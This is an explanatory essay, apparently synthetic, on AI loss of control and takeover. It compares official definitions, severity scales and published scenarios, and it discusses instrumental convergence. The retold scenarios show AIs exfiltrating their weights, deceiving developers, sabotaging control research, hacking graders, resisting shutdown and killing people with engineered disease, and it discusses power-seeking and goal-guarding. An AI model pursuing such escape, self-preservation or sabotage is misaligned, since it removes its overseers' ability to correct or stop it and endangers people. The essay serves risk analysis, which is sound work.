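# Losing control to a conquering AI: whether it would harm people, and whether we could foresee how

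## What loss of control, takeover and extinction mean

Loss of control to artificial intelligence (AI) means that AI systems operate outside human control and people have no clear way, or only a very costly way, to regain it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment guided by more than 100 experts, traces the idea to the computing pioneers Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener. The first edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), lists it among the concerns that led several hundred researchers and developers, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, to sign a statement calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. Catastrophic loss of control remains hypothetical, and most of the literature on it consists of arguments about what future systems would do.

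In a simple version of the argument, developers build an AI that pursues aims they never intended, and it becomes more capable than all of humanity at science, engineering, persuasion and planning. It is reasonable to ask how it would hurt us. People who take the danger seriously often reply that they cannot name the method, that nobody could, and that the AI would win regardless. Some listeners think this is an honest account of being outmatched, while others think it is a claim that no one can check.

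The argument about conquest requires an AI to be *misaligned* in the sense that its aims seriously conflict with what its developers intended. Its aims are the results its behaviour steers towards, whether or not it is conscious. A badly chosen training target can cause misalignment. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, feedback on an AI's answers made it better at convincing human judges but no better at being correct. An AI can also learn the wrong lesson from a good target. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place, and when they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. Bengio and colleagues also use "misaligned" more loosely, for conflict with the intentions of users or society. By that definition, an early chatbot that threatened to blackmail someone counts as misaligned.

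A *superintelligence* is an AI that exceeds every human at almost every mental task. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a lower bar. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) uses the term for AI that does most cognitive work as well as people do. Even a superintelligence could be weaker than eight billion people with their armies, factories and power stations, particularly if it ran on one machine that somebody could unplug. The plain case above therefore assumes that the AI also has a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead in power large enough to overcome all opposition. In a *takeover*, misaligned AI systems use such a lead to seize effectively all power, and a "conquering AI" is one that does so.

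### Three definitions of loss of control

The definition of the broader term, loss of control, matters in practice because California's Senate Bill 53 includes loss of control among the safety incidents that developers of the most advanced AI should report. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) note this in a study for Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models. They reviewed existing definitions and found no agreement among them.

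The most authoritative definitions come from three official or consensus documents. The first is the Safety Report. The second is the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can voluntarily follow to comply with the EU's AI Act. Its definition appears in the *Safety & Security Chapter*, the Future of Life Institute's web edition of the relevant part. The third is *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), which came out of an international meeting of scientists and which Casper and Mindermann revised with others in July 2026.

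| Document | Core of the definition | Can people regain control? | How capable must the AI be? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Report, 2026 | AI operates outside anyone's control | Only at extreme cost, or never | "General-purpose"; no level given |
| EU Code of Practice | People lose "the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model" | The definition is silent | No level given, though the Code's safety and security chapter, which contains the definition, applies only to the most advanced models |
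| Singapore Consensus, 2025 | AI operates outside human control | "No clear path" | "Advanced", with AGI as the example |
| Singapore Consensus, 2026 | Same as in 2025 | Same as in 2025 | "Advanced", with no example |

The EU definition is by far the widest. Stix and colleagues point out that, taken literally, it covers even a coding agent wiping a company's database against instructions. They doubt that the drafters meant this, because the Code treats loss of control as a "systemic risk", which requires a significant impact on the European market. That seems right, but the requirement sets only a minimum size for the harm. The Code treats being hard or impossible to reverse as a contributing feature of systemic risks, not a necessary one. A large failure that engineers fix within a week could therefore meet the EU definition but not the other two.

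The Safety Report's own wording has a smaller inconsistency. Stix and colleagues asked whether its earlier phrase, "no clear path to regaining control", included cases where people regain control at ruinous expense. The 2026 chapter on the subject includes them by describing recovery as "either extremely costly or impossible", but the summary and glossary of the same edition keep the old phrase. Suppose operators could remove an AI from a national power grid only by rebuilding the grid. This would be a loss of control under the chapter's wording, but under the glossary's it would depend on whether a rebuilding plan counts as a clear path.

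The documents say little about how capable an AI must be for people to lose control to it, and the wider literature is split. Some researchers use "loss of control" only for systems smarter than people, or only for superintelligence, whereas the computer scientist Stuart Russell requires only a "sufficiently capable machine". The Singapore group's definition moved closer to Russell's in 2026, when the group dropped AGI as its example. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues go further in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026). They complain that writers on the subject seldom explain what control is, and they define it as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By this definition, people can lose some control to AI far below superintelligence, and have been able to for a long time.

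The complaint is slightly unfair to the Safety Report, whose glossary defines control as the ability to influence a system's behaviour in a desired way. That definition covers control of the AI, whereas Chin and colleagues mean people's control of their own affairs. They observe that writers often assume losing the first leads to losing the second without showing concretely how. Much of the dispute over conquest is about whether the first loss would lead to the second.

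The definitions also differ on whether an AI has to do anything hostile. Casper and Mindermann include cases where people passively cede control by handing over more and more decisions. Bengio and colleagues also recognise passive loss of control, but their main discussion concentrates on active cases, in which AI systems undermine human control. A conquering AI would be an active case.

### Severity and persistence

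Stix and colleagues sort the outcomes by degree on two axes instead of choosing a single definition. *Severity* is how many people an event affects and how badly. *Persistence* is how hard it is to interrupt the harm, which includes stopping the AI from acting further and halting any process it has already started. They compare interrupting the harm to catching a row of dominoes in mid-fall, and treat putting the fallen ones back up as a separate matter.

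The three degrees run from the bottom of both axes to the top:

- **Deviation** covers events that cause some harm or inconvenience and are easy to contain. The authors do not think these deserve the name "loss of control".
- **Bounded loss of control** covers great damage or suffering that people can eventually contain, perhaps at great cost.
- **Strict loss of control** covers harm that is maximally severe and permanent, such as human extinction.

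To draw the lines between them the authors needed a common unit, and they chose money. The boundary between deviation and bounded loss comes from a 2011 US government risk assessment, which treated a cyberattack on data as a national-level event once it caused $1 billion in losses; inflation brings that to about $1.4 billion. At the top is existential catastrophe, the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. A logarithmic scale joins the two, with an event's score given by

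score = 100 × log₁₀(loss in dollars) / log₁₀(5.5 × 10¹⁴)

so that $550 trillion scores 100. The $1.4 billion threshold scores 62, and a trillion-dollar disaster about 81.

The scheme is useful for distinguishing a deleted database from human extinction, though the paper calls its boundaries inexact. It has two weaknesses. The paper's plot of 12 published scenarios uses the same dollar estimate for severity and persistence, so it cannot distinguish a terrible but brief disaster from a mild but permanent one. The paper also excludes disempowerment as too uncertain, yet it describes existential catastrophe as the point where humanity absolutely loses control over its future, and permanent disempowerment would fit that description well. There might be hardly any economic loss in a world where everyone is alive and fed but permanently powerless.

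### Takeover, disempowerment, mass death and extinction

Writers on AI risk often run these four outcomes together, although none of them is simply another name for the next.

A takeover is an event that changes who holds power. *Disempowerment*, which may follow, is the lasting loss of people's ability to shape their future, whether or not they survive. A lasting takeover brings disempowerment almost by definition, but disempowerment might also happen without a takeover if AI systems gradually acquired economic, cultural and governmental influence. Chin and colleagues summarise three forms of disempowerment that Bales distinguished in 2024. AI systems might exercise power over people (domination), undermine their power to get what they want (incapacitation), or play the key part in deciding humanity's future (disenfranchisement), which someone could live under comfortably and barely notice.

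*Mass death* can occur with or without a takeover. An AI might kill millions in a failed takeover attempt, or a human group might kill millions with the help of an AI that it never loses control of. Conversely, an AI that had quietly gained every important form of power might not need to kill anyone. *Extinction* means the death of every human. A catastrophe that killed 99 per cent of people would leave about 80 million alive, and separate evidence bears on whether an AI would pursue the survivors, ignore them or accidentally destroy their surroundings.

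Loss of control in the broad sense need not lead to takeover or extinction. The *International AI Safety Report* of 2025 draws a comparison with computer viruses, which have long spread in large numbers and almost irreversibly without the internet collapsing. It adds that researchers have described only "in broad strokes" how loss of control could lead to catastrophe. The 2026 Singapore document raises the fear that some AI agents may soon become a kind of invasive species in cyberspace. Such agents could be impossible to eradicate and still be far from ruling the world.

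Evidence for one of these outcomes gives only limited support for the next. Suppose, for illustration, that takeover has a one in two chance of happening, that half of takeovers lead to mass death, and that half of those mass deaths end in extinction. The chance of extinction by this route is then one in eight. If an experiment proved that takeover was certain, the chance would rise only to one in four, because the experiment would provide no evidence on whether takeover leads to mass death or mass death to extinction. A laboratory test in which a model disables its monitoring concerns an even earlier step, whether an AI could escape oversight. Concluding from it that anyone would die takes several more assumptions.

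Experts disagree about every step in this chain. Bengio and colleagues report that some consider extinction plausible, while others expect that AI will never acquire the necessary capabilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. They trace the disagreement to three conditions that would all have to hold at once: an AI capable of undermining human control, a tendency to use its capabilities that way, and a deployment that gives it the opportunity.

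The Safety Report was more definite about the AI systems of the day. In February 2026 it judged that they lacked the capabilities to cause loss of control, though they were improving in relevant areas such as autonomous operation. Agents lost track of long tasks and could not reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent computing power, a key step in copying themselves elsewhere. That judgement rests on evidence published before December 2025, when agents could reliably finish some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. The report also found that the length of task agents can handle had doubled every seven months on average since 2019, which means it more than triples in a year. Agents have since gone well past half an hour. Casper and Mindermann repeated the overall judgement in July 2026, but they cite the Safety Report for it, so their agreement adds little independent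 support.

### Four separate questions

The claim that a conquering AI would destroy people by some method nobody can name depends on four questions:

1. Would the AI come into conflict with people at all? It might have strange aims that never collide with human ones, or that it could satisfy more cheaply by trade.
2. If it won, would people survive? Indifference, hostility and some slight regard for human life could lead to very different treatment of the losers.
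3. Could anyone foresee the method? A person might be confident about the result of a contest and ignorant of the moves, but that confidence needs grounds of its own, and physical limits on the stronger side could weaken it.
4. Would there be warning? A failed first attempt would give people a chance to respond. An AI that behaved well until it was sure of success would not.

A person can believe that a conquering AI would harm people and still expect humanity to survive. They can also believe that we couldn't foresee how it would harm people, yet expect years of visible trouble beforehand.

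## How published scenarios describe losing control to AI

Detailed stories of people losing control to AI are rarer than the amount of writing on the subject suggests. Stix and colleagues searched for them in 130 works by academics, think tanks and government agencies. They first looked for passages that narrate the events leading to a disaster or argue in close detail how an AI could cause one. They then kept the 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four definitions of loss of control, including the Safety Report's and the EU Code's. For only 12 of those could they roughly estimate the outcome's cost in money, and these made the final selection.

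Four of the 12 scenarios end in human extinction. Two others involve engineered pandemics, two involve disruption of critical infrastructure, and the remaining four involve a large war, a cyberattack, an economic collapse and the slow manipulation of a population. The four extinction scenarios count as strict loss of control and the other eight as bounded, meaning that people eventually contain the damage. Stix and colleagues suggest two reasons why extinction scenarios are scarcer. Writers may struggle to describe them clearly because so much about them is unknown, or there may not be many ways to kill everyone. Only the second explanation would be reassuring, and only mildly. Researchers at RAND, an American policy research organisation, have examined that possibility separately.

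Stix and colleagues acknowledge that their cost estimates are rough. For half of the scenarios they found an existing estimate for a similar disaster, and for the rest they calculated their own. Their figure for extinction, $543.5 trillion, is the average of the world's total wealth and a calculation by the legal scholar Richard Posner that values a human life at $50,000. American agencies use more than $10 million per life when assessing safety rules, which would make the cost of extinction over a hundred times higher. At the low end is a scenario in which an email assistant gradually makes people anxious about writing to one another. Stix and colleagues assumed that this would give an anxiety disorder to one more American adult in every hundred, and multiplied 2.74 million people by $2,305 in medical costs to get about $6.3 billion a year.

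On their scale the email story scores about 66, a $13 trillion collapse of infrastructure 89, and extinction 100. Because the scale is logarithmic, the 11 points between a recoverable disaster and the death of everyone represent a much larger difference in harm than they appear to. A score also depends on where the writer ends the story. In a 2022 scenario by Rohin Shah and colleagues, an AI secretly copies itself onto other computers, steals billions of dollars and bribes the people who are supposed to check its work. The estimated damage is $3 billion, roughly the sum stolen, which makes this one of the mildest of the 12 scenarios. Other authors start from almost the same events and continue to human extinction.

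Stix and colleagues use "concrete" to describe a scenario's outcome, which is the most important detail for the question of whether anyone can name the method. Extinction passes their price test automatically, because the calculation is the same however people die, and they acknowledge that this may distort their sample. Of the four passages they quote for extinction as an outcome, only one describes how people die. Two of the others come from the philosophers Leonard Dung and Joseph Carlsmith. Dung calls extinction the most likely form of permanent disempowerment, and Carlsmith calls it "one salient route" to disempowerment.

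The 12 scenarios are also not independent of each other. Three come from one 2023 paper by Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell, and two of those are the best and worst endings of a single story. The review also leaves out gradual disempowerment, so it is of little use for understanding futures where people lose power without a disaster whose cost could be estimated.

### Whether people could recover

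Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, sorts scenarios by what people could still do about them. The first division, which uses the Safety Report's wording, is between scenarios where regaining control is "extremely costly" and those where it is "impossible". In the first case, governments need a plan for containing the AI, removing it and rebuilding afterwards. In the second, no such plan would help, so people would need to harden power stations, factories and networks beforehand to stop an AI from gaining a decisive lead by capturing them. Gruetzemacher expects people to survive in some of these irreversible scenarios, but to be permanently marginal.

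The recoverable cases are either adversarial, where an AI intentionally undermines human control, or accidental, where control slips away because people have become too dependent on AI or because many AI systems interact faster than anyone can supervise. Accidents among interacting systems stop when the connection between them is broken, so Gruetzemacher recommends circuit-breakers, automatic cut-offs like those that halt share trading in a crash. An adversary adapts, so authorities would have to escalate in steps and hold each step until they had checked that the threat was gone.

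The steps come in three classes:

- **Class 0** measures disrupt no more than a single data centre.
- **Class 1** measures shut down computing clusters, parts of the network or fleets of robots.
- **Class 2** measures shut down power and industry on a large scale, which could itself cut off food, water and medical care for billions of people.

Even a Class 2 shutdown might not stop an AI permanently. Gruetzemacher imagines one that has hidden pieces of itself on household devices, along with a program that monitors the news and restarts the AI when the emergency measures end.

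The scheme is more useful for fast events than for slow ones. Gruetzemacher classifies gradual disempowerment as accidental loss of control, for which the remedy is the circuit-breaker. But a circuit-breaker needs a sudden change to trip it, and a dependence that builds up over many years might never produce one. It could also be hard to tell an accident from an attack, because an AI can resist its operators fiercely while pursuing exactly the task they set.

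### Three stories in which an AI takes control

The best-known recent story of conquest is in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that superintelligence would kill everyone. In the story, a company called Galvanic trains an AI called Sable, which has a lasting memory, performs better the more chips it runs on at once, and reasons in strings of numbers that people cannot read. Before releasing Sable, Galvanic leaves it running overnight on 200,000 chips to work on famous unsolved problems in mathematics.

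Yudkowsky and Soares never spell out what Sable wants in human terms. Training has left it with a complicated mix of odd preferences, but no hatred of people. During the long night, it works out that it could satisfy more of those preferences if Galvanic did not control it. It solves some of the problems without openly rebelling, but arranges its work so that the next round of training will strengthen its tendency to seek freedom.

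Galvanic then releases Sable, and copies of it take ordinary jobs in many companies. The copies secretly cooperate. They smuggle out Sable's *weights*, the numbers that make up a trained model, and run it on computers that Galvanic does not know about. Sable steals money, hires people who may not realise that their employer is an AI, and hinders other AI projects that could produce a competitor. It still depends on human workers for electricity and chips, so if it killed everyone at this stage, it would stop running too.

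Its solution is an engineered disease. Many people fall ill and need treatments that only AI can design, so governments and companies give AI more chips. They also build robots to replace the workers who have died, and the resulting industry will eventually make people unnecessary. Sable later learns how to make itself far more intelligent while keeping its aims, and the resulting superintelligence puts the whole planet to use. The last people die because their surroundings no longer support life.

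Galvanic had its best chance to prevent this before the overnight run, or at least before it released an AI whose reasoning nobody could follow. Once the copies have escaped, hardly anyone in the story knows there is anything to stop. Yudkowsky and Soares name the disease as the turning point, but they offer the whole plot as an illustration and expect real events to go differently. The story is most specific while Sable is weak, when its thefts and deceptions are things human criminals do. It becomes much vaguer once Sable is superintelligent. This is consistent with Yudkowsky and Soares's view that people can't predict a superintelligence's methods, but the final victory is therefore the least explained part of the story.

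*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a month-by-month forecast in which no AI has to escape. The project was led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. The team says it wrote the "race" ending first, without aiming for any particular result, and added the more hopeful "slowdown" ending afterwards.

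In this forecast a fictional company, OpenBrain, concentrates on AI that speeds up AI research. By early 2026 its system Agent-1 makes the company's progress on algorithms 50 per cent faster than it would be with human researchers alone. Agent-2 raises the speed to three times the human rate in January 2027, and Agent-3 raises it to ten times by June. In September, 300,000 copies of Agent-4 run at about 50 times human thinking speed, and the company makes a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week, limited mainly by computing power for experiments. Superintelligence arrives in December.

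Agent-4's aims come from how OpenBrain trains it. Training mostly rewards success at hard tasks, and only a small part concerns honesty. The company can check honesty only in a narrow range of cases, so it often rewards whatever looks honest. Agent-4 comes to care about succeeding at its tasks and advancing AI research, and it treats the company's other rules as obstacles to work around.

People get a clear chance to stop Agent-4. OpenBrain's researchers find signs that it is secretly sabotaging the research meant to control its successor, and a committee of company and government officials has to choose between returning to a safer model and continuing with Agent-4. China's leading project is about two months behind. In the race ending, the committee continues with Agent-4. A quick fix makes the warning signs disappear, and Agent-4 designs Agent-5 to serve Agent-4's aims.

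From then on people voluntarily hand over control of nearly everything. Agent-5 gives excellent advice, so officials rely on it. The American and Chinese governments each fear the other's AI-run industry, so both let their AIs build robot factories very quickly. The two countries' AIs then negotiate a peace treaty that is really a bargain between the AIs at humanity's expense. A joint successor called Consensus-1 replaces both AIs, supposedly to enforce the treaty.

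For about three months, Consensus-1 fills the prairies and ice caps with factories and solar panels and works around the people in its way. In mid-2030 it decides that they are too much of an obstacle and kills nearly everyone with biological weapons, and drones hunt down the survivors. This is the only extinction outcome in the review by Stix and colleagues where the quoted passage includes the method of killing. But by then Consensus-1 already controls the industry and the machines, and people have no realistic way to resist, so it would have had plenty of time to try something else if the weapons had failed.

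Vitalik Buterin (2025), co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objects to the ending in detail in *My response to AI 2027*. He argues that extinction by disease is far less certain than the story suggests. A world that can build Consensus-1 would have other technology far beyond today's, but in the story only one side benefits from it. Buterin wants individuals to have AI that runs on their own machines and is loyal to them. Kokotajlo, replying in the discussion *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, points out that in the race ending nobody learns how to make an AI loyal to anyone, although OpenBrain believes it has. He adds that if a smaller group did learn how in 2028, it would be too late, and OpenBrain or its AI might sabotage the work.

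This objection depends mainly on whether the defenders have capable AI they can trust, and little on biology. If they have it, the attack might well fail, and Consensus-1 might never have reached a position to try it. Without it, better medicine would close off one method and leave the others open. Kokotajlo's co-author Eli Lifland adds in the same discussion that whether people in 2028 can *tell* if an AI is aligned may matter more than whether they can build an aligned one of human ability. In the race ending, OpenBrain goes ahead because it can't tell, which supports his point.

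Kokotajlo and his co-authors have revised their dates several times. A note from November 2025 explains that 2027 was their single most likely year for artificial general intelligence, and that their median estimates were somewhat later. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 during that quarter. An automated coder is an AI so good at programming that the leading company would rather dismiss its human programmers than give it up. In the next revision, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo, Lifland and a colleague compared their story with events and found that progress was running at roughly 70 to 90 per cent of the speed they had described. At 75 per cent, the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027.

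They also list misses. For example, the Chinese government had not merged its AI projects into one, which it does in the story in mid-2026. The overall record is good for such a specific forecast, but it covers the early chapters about programming, computing power and money. It does not yet test Agent-4's motives or the bargain between the AIs, and the story depends on both. The group itself already doubts its assumption that a single company would dominate. In its early-2026 scenario *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, OpenBrain has two rivals only a month behind.

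A third story, "CyberChain Reaction", involves a much less capable AI. Nidhi Kalra and Benjamin Boudreaux, two RAND researchers, wrote it for a 2025 post called *Not Just Superintelligence*, and Stix and colleagues include it among their 12. Companies and public agencies adopt an AI that defends computer networks, and security incidents fall sharply. By 2027 every sector uses it. In 2028 it starts to pursue perfect security. It floods staff with alerts, acts without waiting for their response, and then treats their slowness as a risk and locks administrators out.

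When people try to shut it down, the AI classes the attempt as an attack and tightens its restrictions. Work at hospitals and ports slows almost to a stop. Operators eventually take the affected systems offline, but the AI is embedded in backups and in the machines' low-level software, and it resists removal. The United States asks other countries for aid. Recovery is slow because there are few staff and many records are inaccessible.

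This AI takes the job it was built for much too far, but it has no secret ambition. All its power comes from access that people gave it because it worked well. They could have limited that access before 2027 without giving up much, and could probably still have intervened when the first administrators were locked out. Stix and colleagues describe every step, and network engineers would recognise most of them. The scenario isn't a takeover, because the AI never holds effectively all power and people get their systems back. Stix and colleagues estimate the cost at $13.3 trillion. They scaled the costs of two real hurricanes up to the size of the United States and took the midpoint, although the two figures differ by a factor of 20.

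The story also shows how hard it would be to apply Gruetzemacher's division between adversarial and accidental cases during an emergency. The cause looks accidental because nobody built a hostile system. But the AI anticipates its operators and fights back, and a circuit-breaker it already controls would be useless, so officials would have to respond as if they faced an enemy.

### Amodei's warning about the internet

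In September 2026, Dario Amodei, who runs the leading AI company Anthropic, published a scenario in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). It starts from a real incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and that were unrelated to their task. Some agents sacrificed themselves for the success of the group. The swarm also tried to break into the program that was grading its performance.

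Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. Amodei worries about a swarm that is equally misaligned but more capable. He warns that within 6 to 12 months, between about March and September 2027, such a swarm might seize the whole internet by building a lasting *botnet*, a large group of hijacked computers under one controller. The summary in the news report *Anthropic CEO calls for immediate slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) gives only the earlier date, and the headline may suggest a halt. Amodei proposes to slow the improvement of AI while training continues. Outside evaluators would work inside each company, companies in democracies would agree on limits, and governments would then seek a global agreement.

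Taking over the internet in this sense falls far short of taking over the world. Amodei estimates the potential damage at hundreds of billions of dollars. That would score roughly 75 to 81 on the scale that Stix and colleagues use, which is a bounded loss of control far below extinction. In the essay, he adds that the damage would keep growing if AI became more powerful without the necessary guardrails, but he does not describe how the botnet could lead to anything worse.

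The warning is better supported than most scenarios because the misbehaviour has already happened, and Amodei says that less severe incidents have occurred across the industry, including at Anthropic. The dates are less well supported. They depend on how quickly such swarms gain ability, and the essay relies on Amodei's judgement of this, informed by an inside view of a company where AI has begun to speed up the building of AI. Amodei also has a stake in the proposed rules, which would bind both Anthropic and its competitors.

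The follow-up essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) rejects the idea that AI carries a fixed chance of disaster. It argues that whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully developers train it, how well they can see what is going on inside it, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. Galvanic and OpenBrain both fail to hold their models back, so Yudkowsky, Soares and Kokotajlo could accept much of this argument. They would probably disagree with Amodei about how many warnings a company would get.

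### Losing control with no conqueror

In all the stories so far, an identifiable AI or group of AIs does something that people would want to stop. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this kind of quick, overt takeover with *accumulative* loss of control, in which smaller harms and weaknesses build up until some event causes people to lose control. In that case there may be no particular AI to blame, and perhaps no single day on which control was lost.

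Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, gave an early and influential account of losing control to AI in a 2019 essay, "What failure looks like". The essay starts from the fact that machine learning works best on goals that people can measure. It is easier to train a system to reduce reported crime than to make people safe, and easier to raise people's reported satisfaction than to help them live well. At first, improving the measure also improves the outcome, so police forces and companies that adopt such systems get good results. As the systems become more powerful, they find ways to improve the measure without improving the outcome. A system trained to reduce reported crime might discourage victims from reporting if that lowers the number more than catching burglars does.

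People would notice some of this and try to correct it. But their corrections would also use measurable targets, and powerful systems would learn to satisfy those too. Christiano expects that human reasoning would gradually stop being able to compete with systems trained to manipulate and mislead. Society would still seem to function, and some people might think it was doing better than ever. This half of the essay describes no decisive method because no single act takes control away from people. Each manager who buys a system has a sensible reason, and a person could follow every purchase without seeing how to reverse their combined effect.

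The second half is closer to conquest. Christiano suggests that training might by chance produce systems that seek influence, and that these would behave well as long as that gained them more influence. They could end up throughout the economy without any of them being in charge. Then a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack makes some of them fail or stop cooperating. Those failures set off others, and people can no longer run things without the systems. Barrett and colleagues' accumulative pattern, including its tipping point, fits this half well but doesn't fit the first half, where things just keep getting worse.

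Critch and Russell tell a related story about a "production web", a network of automated companies that trade mainly with each other. Stix and colleagues count its best and worst endings as two scenarios. By the end everyone can see the problem, but people cannot agree on when and how to shut the network down. In the best case they manage it and suffer decades of economic disruption, with shortages and possibly famine. In the worst case, which is one of the four extinctions in the review, humanity dies out before it can organise a defence, even though no single AI conquers it.

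Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues make the most general version of the argument in a 2025 paper, *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that large institutions serve people now partly because of laws and good intentions, but largely because they need people. Companies need workers and customers, states need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and cultures spread only through people who like them. Being needed gives ordinary people influence even where nobody has decided to grant it. If AI can fill all of these roles better and more cheaply, people lose that influence, even though no AI has taken it by force.

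The process starts with sensible decisions, such as a company replacing staff with AI because its competitors have. As profits from AI grow and wages shrink, the state comes to depend on taxing AI companies and has less to lose by ignoring its citizens. The paper compares this to countries that live off oil revenue, whose governments are often not very accountable to their people. AI also produces more of the news, entertainment and companionship that shape what citizens ask for. The changes in the economy, the state and culture then reinforce each other. Companies use their wealth to influence the law, the law speeds up automation, and a culture made largely by AI makes the result look normal. As Chin and colleagues summarise it, people end up unable to command resources or influence outcomes in any meaningful way.

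Kulveit and colleagues argue that asking faithful AIs to keep people in charge would not be enough, because faithful AI does not solve the problem of coordination. A company that keeps its human staff loses business to one that doesn't, and a country that slows down worries about its rivals, whatever their AIs advise. This explains well why the loss of control would continue, but it is less convincing as an argument that the loss would be permanent. A government that still relies on human officials and soldiers could reverse it through taxes, bans or nationalisation if the public were angry enough. For the loss to last, AI would have to replace those people too. Kulveit and colleagues do expect this, but it would give a society many years in which to object.

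It also isn't clear that everybody would lose power. The owners of the most valuable AI could keep a great deal of it for some time, and the result might look more like an extreme oligarchy than human disempowerment. Kulveit and colleagues think competition would eventually weaken the owners too, because an owner who overrules better AI judgement falls behind, but this is one of the more speculative parts of their case.

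A slow loss of control is harder to pinpoint than one in the conquest stories. OpenBrain's committee knows the day it made its choice, but Stix and colleagues warn that loss of control can be a "creeping problem", in which nobody can say when it happened. Kulveit and colleagues therefore want researchers to measure how much influence people still have over the economy, culture and the state, and they propose limits on AI's influence in each. The best time to act would be while AI was still making most people better off, when there would be little public demand for action.

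### The scenarios compared

| Scenario | The AI's aim | Where its power comes from | Last good chance to stop it | What happens to people | Is the decisive method named? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sable | Strange preferences left by training | Escape, theft, hired helpers, then dependence on AI medicine and robots | Before Galvanic releases it | Extinction | In part: a disease, then unspecified technology |
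| *AI 2027*, race ending | Success at tasks and faster AI research | Governments and companies hand it over | The committee's vote on Agent-4 | Extinction | Yes: biological weapons and drones |
| CyberChain Reaction | Perfect network security | Access that its users granted | Before it is in every sector | Severe disruption and slow recovery | Yes |
| Amodei's botnet | No fixed aim given | Hijacked computers | Before more capable swarms exist | Damage of hundreds of billions of dollars, possibly rising | Yes, for the internet only |
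| "What failure looks like" | Measurable targets, and in some systems influence | Widespread adoption | No single moment | Gradual loss of control, perhaps ending in a chain of failures | There may be no decisive act |
| *Gradual Disempowerment* | No shared aim needed | Competition to replace people | No single moment | Lasting loss of influence, with survival uncertain | There is no decisive act |

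## Why an AI indifferent to people might come into conflict with them

Sable and Agent-4 turn against people because people could interfere with what they are trying to do, not because they hate anyone. The argument that a great many AIs would behave this way is much older than either story. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2007) argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would tend to protect themselves, guard their goals against modification and acquire resources. He called these tendencies "drives" and expected them to appear unless designers deliberately counteracted them.

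In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom combined two theses. According to the *orthogonality thesis*, more or less any level of intelligence could go together with more or less any final goal, something an agent pursues for its own sake. A superintelligence might care only about calculating the digits of pi. According to the *instrumental convergence thesis*, agents with very different final goals would pursue many of the same means, because these help with nearly every goal. Bostrom dislikes calling this a "drive", which suggests an urge. People with all sorts of aims fill in tax returns, though hardly any have an urge to, because trouble with the tax office would interfere with most of those aims.

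The full argument for conflict needs a few more steps:

1. An AI has a goal that it can advance by acting in the world over a long period.
2. Staying in operation, keeping the goal and gaining resources would help with almost any such goal.
3. People can switch the AI off, change its goal or build rivals to it, and they hold most of the resources.
4. The AI therefore has a reason to take these powers away from people.
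5. It is indifferent to people, so nothing in its goal outweighs that reason.
6. Taking the powers away would serve its goal better than leaving people alone or trading with them.
7. It would therefore disempower people if it could.

The list includes the assumptions that the AI is indifferent to people and that it would gain more from conflict than from trade. Most of the serious disagreement is about these two. The list doesn't include an assumption that the AI hates people.

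### Why different goals call for the same means

An AI that calculates pi produces no more digits once somebody switches it off, so it has a reason to prevent this even if it places no value on its own existence. It has a similar reason to stop its developers from retraining it for a different job, because the retrained AI would not calculate pi. Bostrom thinks that keeping the goal would matter even more than survival for software, because a program that can copy itself loses little when one copy stops if the other copies have the same goal.

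If an AI's goal has no upper limit, such as calculating as many digits of pi as possible, more computers always help. Bostrom argues that extra resources can also help with a modest goal, such as making exactly 32 paperclips. Once the AI has made them, it can use more resources to count them again and check the count. Each check adds less certainty than the one before, but if the AI gives up nothing to get the resources and has no better use for them, it never has a reason to stop. The example depends on the AI treating a minute gain in certainty as worth having. An AI that was satisfied with being fairly sure would make its paperclips and stop, without coming into conflict with people.

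An AI indifferent to people might still have two reasons to act against them, which Bostrom gives in a footnote: "Human beings might constitute potential threats; they certainly constitute physical resources." People could threaten the AI's goal by shutting it down or building a competitor with a different goal. They also use land, power stations and factories that the AI could use for something else.

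The thesis covers *almost* any goal because there are exceptions. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* gives the examples of an AI whose goal is to use as few resources as possible, and of a weak AI that destroys itself to make way for a stronger one with the same goal. Bostrom adds that an AI might not bother to expand if it lacked the technology to expand without using many resources, or if rivals of similar strength had already taken the available resources. It might also change its own goal to win trust, by coming to value keeping promises for its own sake and letting others verify this.

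Bostrom also accepts that cooperating with people could be the best way for the AI to get its digits of pi. But the AI would stop cooperating as soon as it expected to get more digits by destroying humanity.

### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Sceptics have long suspected that these arguments wrongly attribute human ambition to machines. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) tried to settle the matter mathematically in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They describe the world as a set of separate states. At each step an agent chooses an action that takes it to another state, and each state gives it a reward. These rewards represent the agent's goal. A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy collects as much reward as possible.

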